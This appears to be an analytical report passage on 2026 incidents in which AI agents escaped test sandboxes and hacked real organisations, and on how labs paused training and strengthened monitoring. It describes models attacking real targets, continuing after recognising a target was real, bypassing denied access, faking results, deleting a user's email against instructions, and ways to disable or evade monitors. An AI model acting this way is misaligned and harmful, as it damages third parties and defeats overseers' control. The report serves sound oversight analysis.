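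In the most serious case, four runs of an older model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and extracted passwords and several hundred rows of data. In the second, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic considers these incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had been given false information. That explanation is less convincing for the older model, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

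Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, if the runs were independent, a laboratory would have about a 4% chance of at least one such incident in 1,000 runs and a more than 99% chance in 141,006. The runs weren't independent, since four of the six came from the same faulty test, but a company that runs so many tests shouldn't rely on each one being unlikely to go wrong.

OpenAI had a similar incident at Irregular, which notified it on 29 July. Again, a faulty setup gave a model internet access, and the model attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Two competing laboratories had depended on the same contractor. An outside evaluator can provide a useful second opinion, but it doesn't provide independent protection if every client's tests share one mistake.

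Detection was slow in other cases too. The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health database in June. The agent seems to have been trying to get information for a task after the system denied it access.

| Incident | Break-in | Company identified it | Told the victims or authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
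| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| OpenAI agent at Australian health database | June | August | 10 September |

In all three cases, D was longer than H. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either, so the laboratories couldn't count on victims to alert them.

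Meta and Google also reported that their models had hacked other organisations. The Straits Times says that Google's Gemini got into one system by guessing a password and into two others with publicly listed credentials. These methods are simple, so a containment failure can harm somebody even if the model isn't exceptionally capable.

In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. No barrier had failed, because the institute's staff had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this test from the misconfigured ones. The institute was relying on the model to stay within its instructions, and fixing a sandbox would not have ensured that.

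Nobody has a reliable total of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. METR had documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios reported that laboratories and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that figure covered problematic behaviour in general, much of which may have harmed nobody.

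### Agents with access to everything

People who install an AI agent often decide for themselves how much to risk. OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's computer and can act without waiting for a request. Krebs on Security (2026) observes that it is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life, including email, files, calendar and chat accounts. The more access users grant, the more they depend on nobody misleading or hijacking the agent.

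Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, said she had told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. Nobody had hacked the agent, so the incident isn't evidence about attackers, but it does show that her way of stopping the agent was too slow. An agent that deletes 50 messages a minute would delete 200 if its owner needed four minutes to reach the computer. The owner might recover those from a backup, but couldn't recall 200 private messages that a hijacked agent had sent to a stranger.

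The instruction to confirm was also a weak control because it worked only if the agent followed it. A separate program that blocked deletions until Yue pressed a button would have worked even if the agent ignored her instruction. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, launched in 2025 with a control closer to this. It asked users before it edited files or ran most commands, and the option to skip these questions had "dangerously" in its name. Such controls can also have flaws. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI's coding agents could in principle have bypassed their restrictions and done anything their user could do.

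Other OpenClaw users left the agent open to outsiders. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. A stranger who opened a misconfigured one could read the agent's passwords and keys, read months of private messages and impersonate the agent's owner. James Wilson, a technology editor, told Krebs that far too many people run OpenClaw on their personal computers without isolating it.

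In January 2026 an attacker used a prompt injection against Cline, an AI coding assistant, to get a malicious package into an official update. The update installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' knowledge or consent, so those owners were unlikely to have planned a fallback for it.

According to Willison, an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private data, receives material from outsiders and can send information out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these prevents that kind of theft, although a hijacked agent could still delete files. OpenClaw has all three when given full access. A user who gives it a spare computer, a new email account and no bank login has limited the possible damage and isn't betting much. Someone who installs it on a work laptop is also betting with the employer's data, perhaps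 without the employer knowing.

O'Reilly expects agents like OpenClaw to become common in companies whatever the security risks, because they are useful. He may be right, but their usefulness explains why people take the risk without reducing it. OpenClaw is also free, so its popularity is better evidence of users' willingness to accept the risk than of the plans of companies that sell agents.

### Companies that stopped work

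The laboratories have admitted that their protections can fail. After further analysis of its incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Such admissions are easy to make, however, and many came after break-ins, so stopping work is stronger evidence that a company isn't simply trusting its defences to hold.

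In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened and tested its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also suspended many tasks that let models run code or use the internet, and it acknowledged significant costs and delays. Its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

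Despite the repairs, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it had contained the incident. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company barred internet access and had teams of AI agents attack its defences before resuming training on 1 October.

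Those agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, so the second pause, which lasted 11 days, evidently exposed problems that the August work had missed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording leaves open a more difficult route, which a persistent agent might still find.

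Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also suspended higher-risk training on unreleased models for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold at the end of August, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. This was costly because it delayed features that customers would pay for.

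OpenAI's August measures were partly a response to what other models had already done and partly a precaution against what Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be able to do. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. It then required its strictest safeguards for work on Astra and kept a significant number of tasks paused until their environments met the new standard. This differs from releasing Atlas with a warning about prompt injection, and it counts against the idea that the company always puts speed first.

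### Repairs and fallbacks

Most of these measures responded to incidents that had already happened. OpenAI paused training after other people's systems had been broken into, not after the alarm of 27 June, when stopping the test might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the first of its own incidents. The plan in place before the last break-in was still a bet, even though a pause of this kind can prevent the next one.

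The transfer of Anthropic's engineers is harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reports that it started in April, before the company knew about any of the three incidents, so Anthropic was evidently putting more resources into security before its own failures forced it to. But adding engineers wasn't enough to prevent the tests from running without real-time monitoring until July.

Companies can also add a fallback when they repair a failure. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring software finds a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Anthropic has built a tool that automatically ends a task if a model seems to be trying to escape.

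If OpenAI's software recognised the problem at once and staff followed the rule, D + R would be about an hour. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the July break-in, so an hour would have been fast enough, but a future agent might need much less than a day. The software also has to monitor the right activity. In a pilot review, METR and its partner Redwood Research estimated that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring. They also found ways to switch off monitoring for new agents and to keep hundreds of an agent's actions from being checked. OpenAI said in October that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not verified the repairs.
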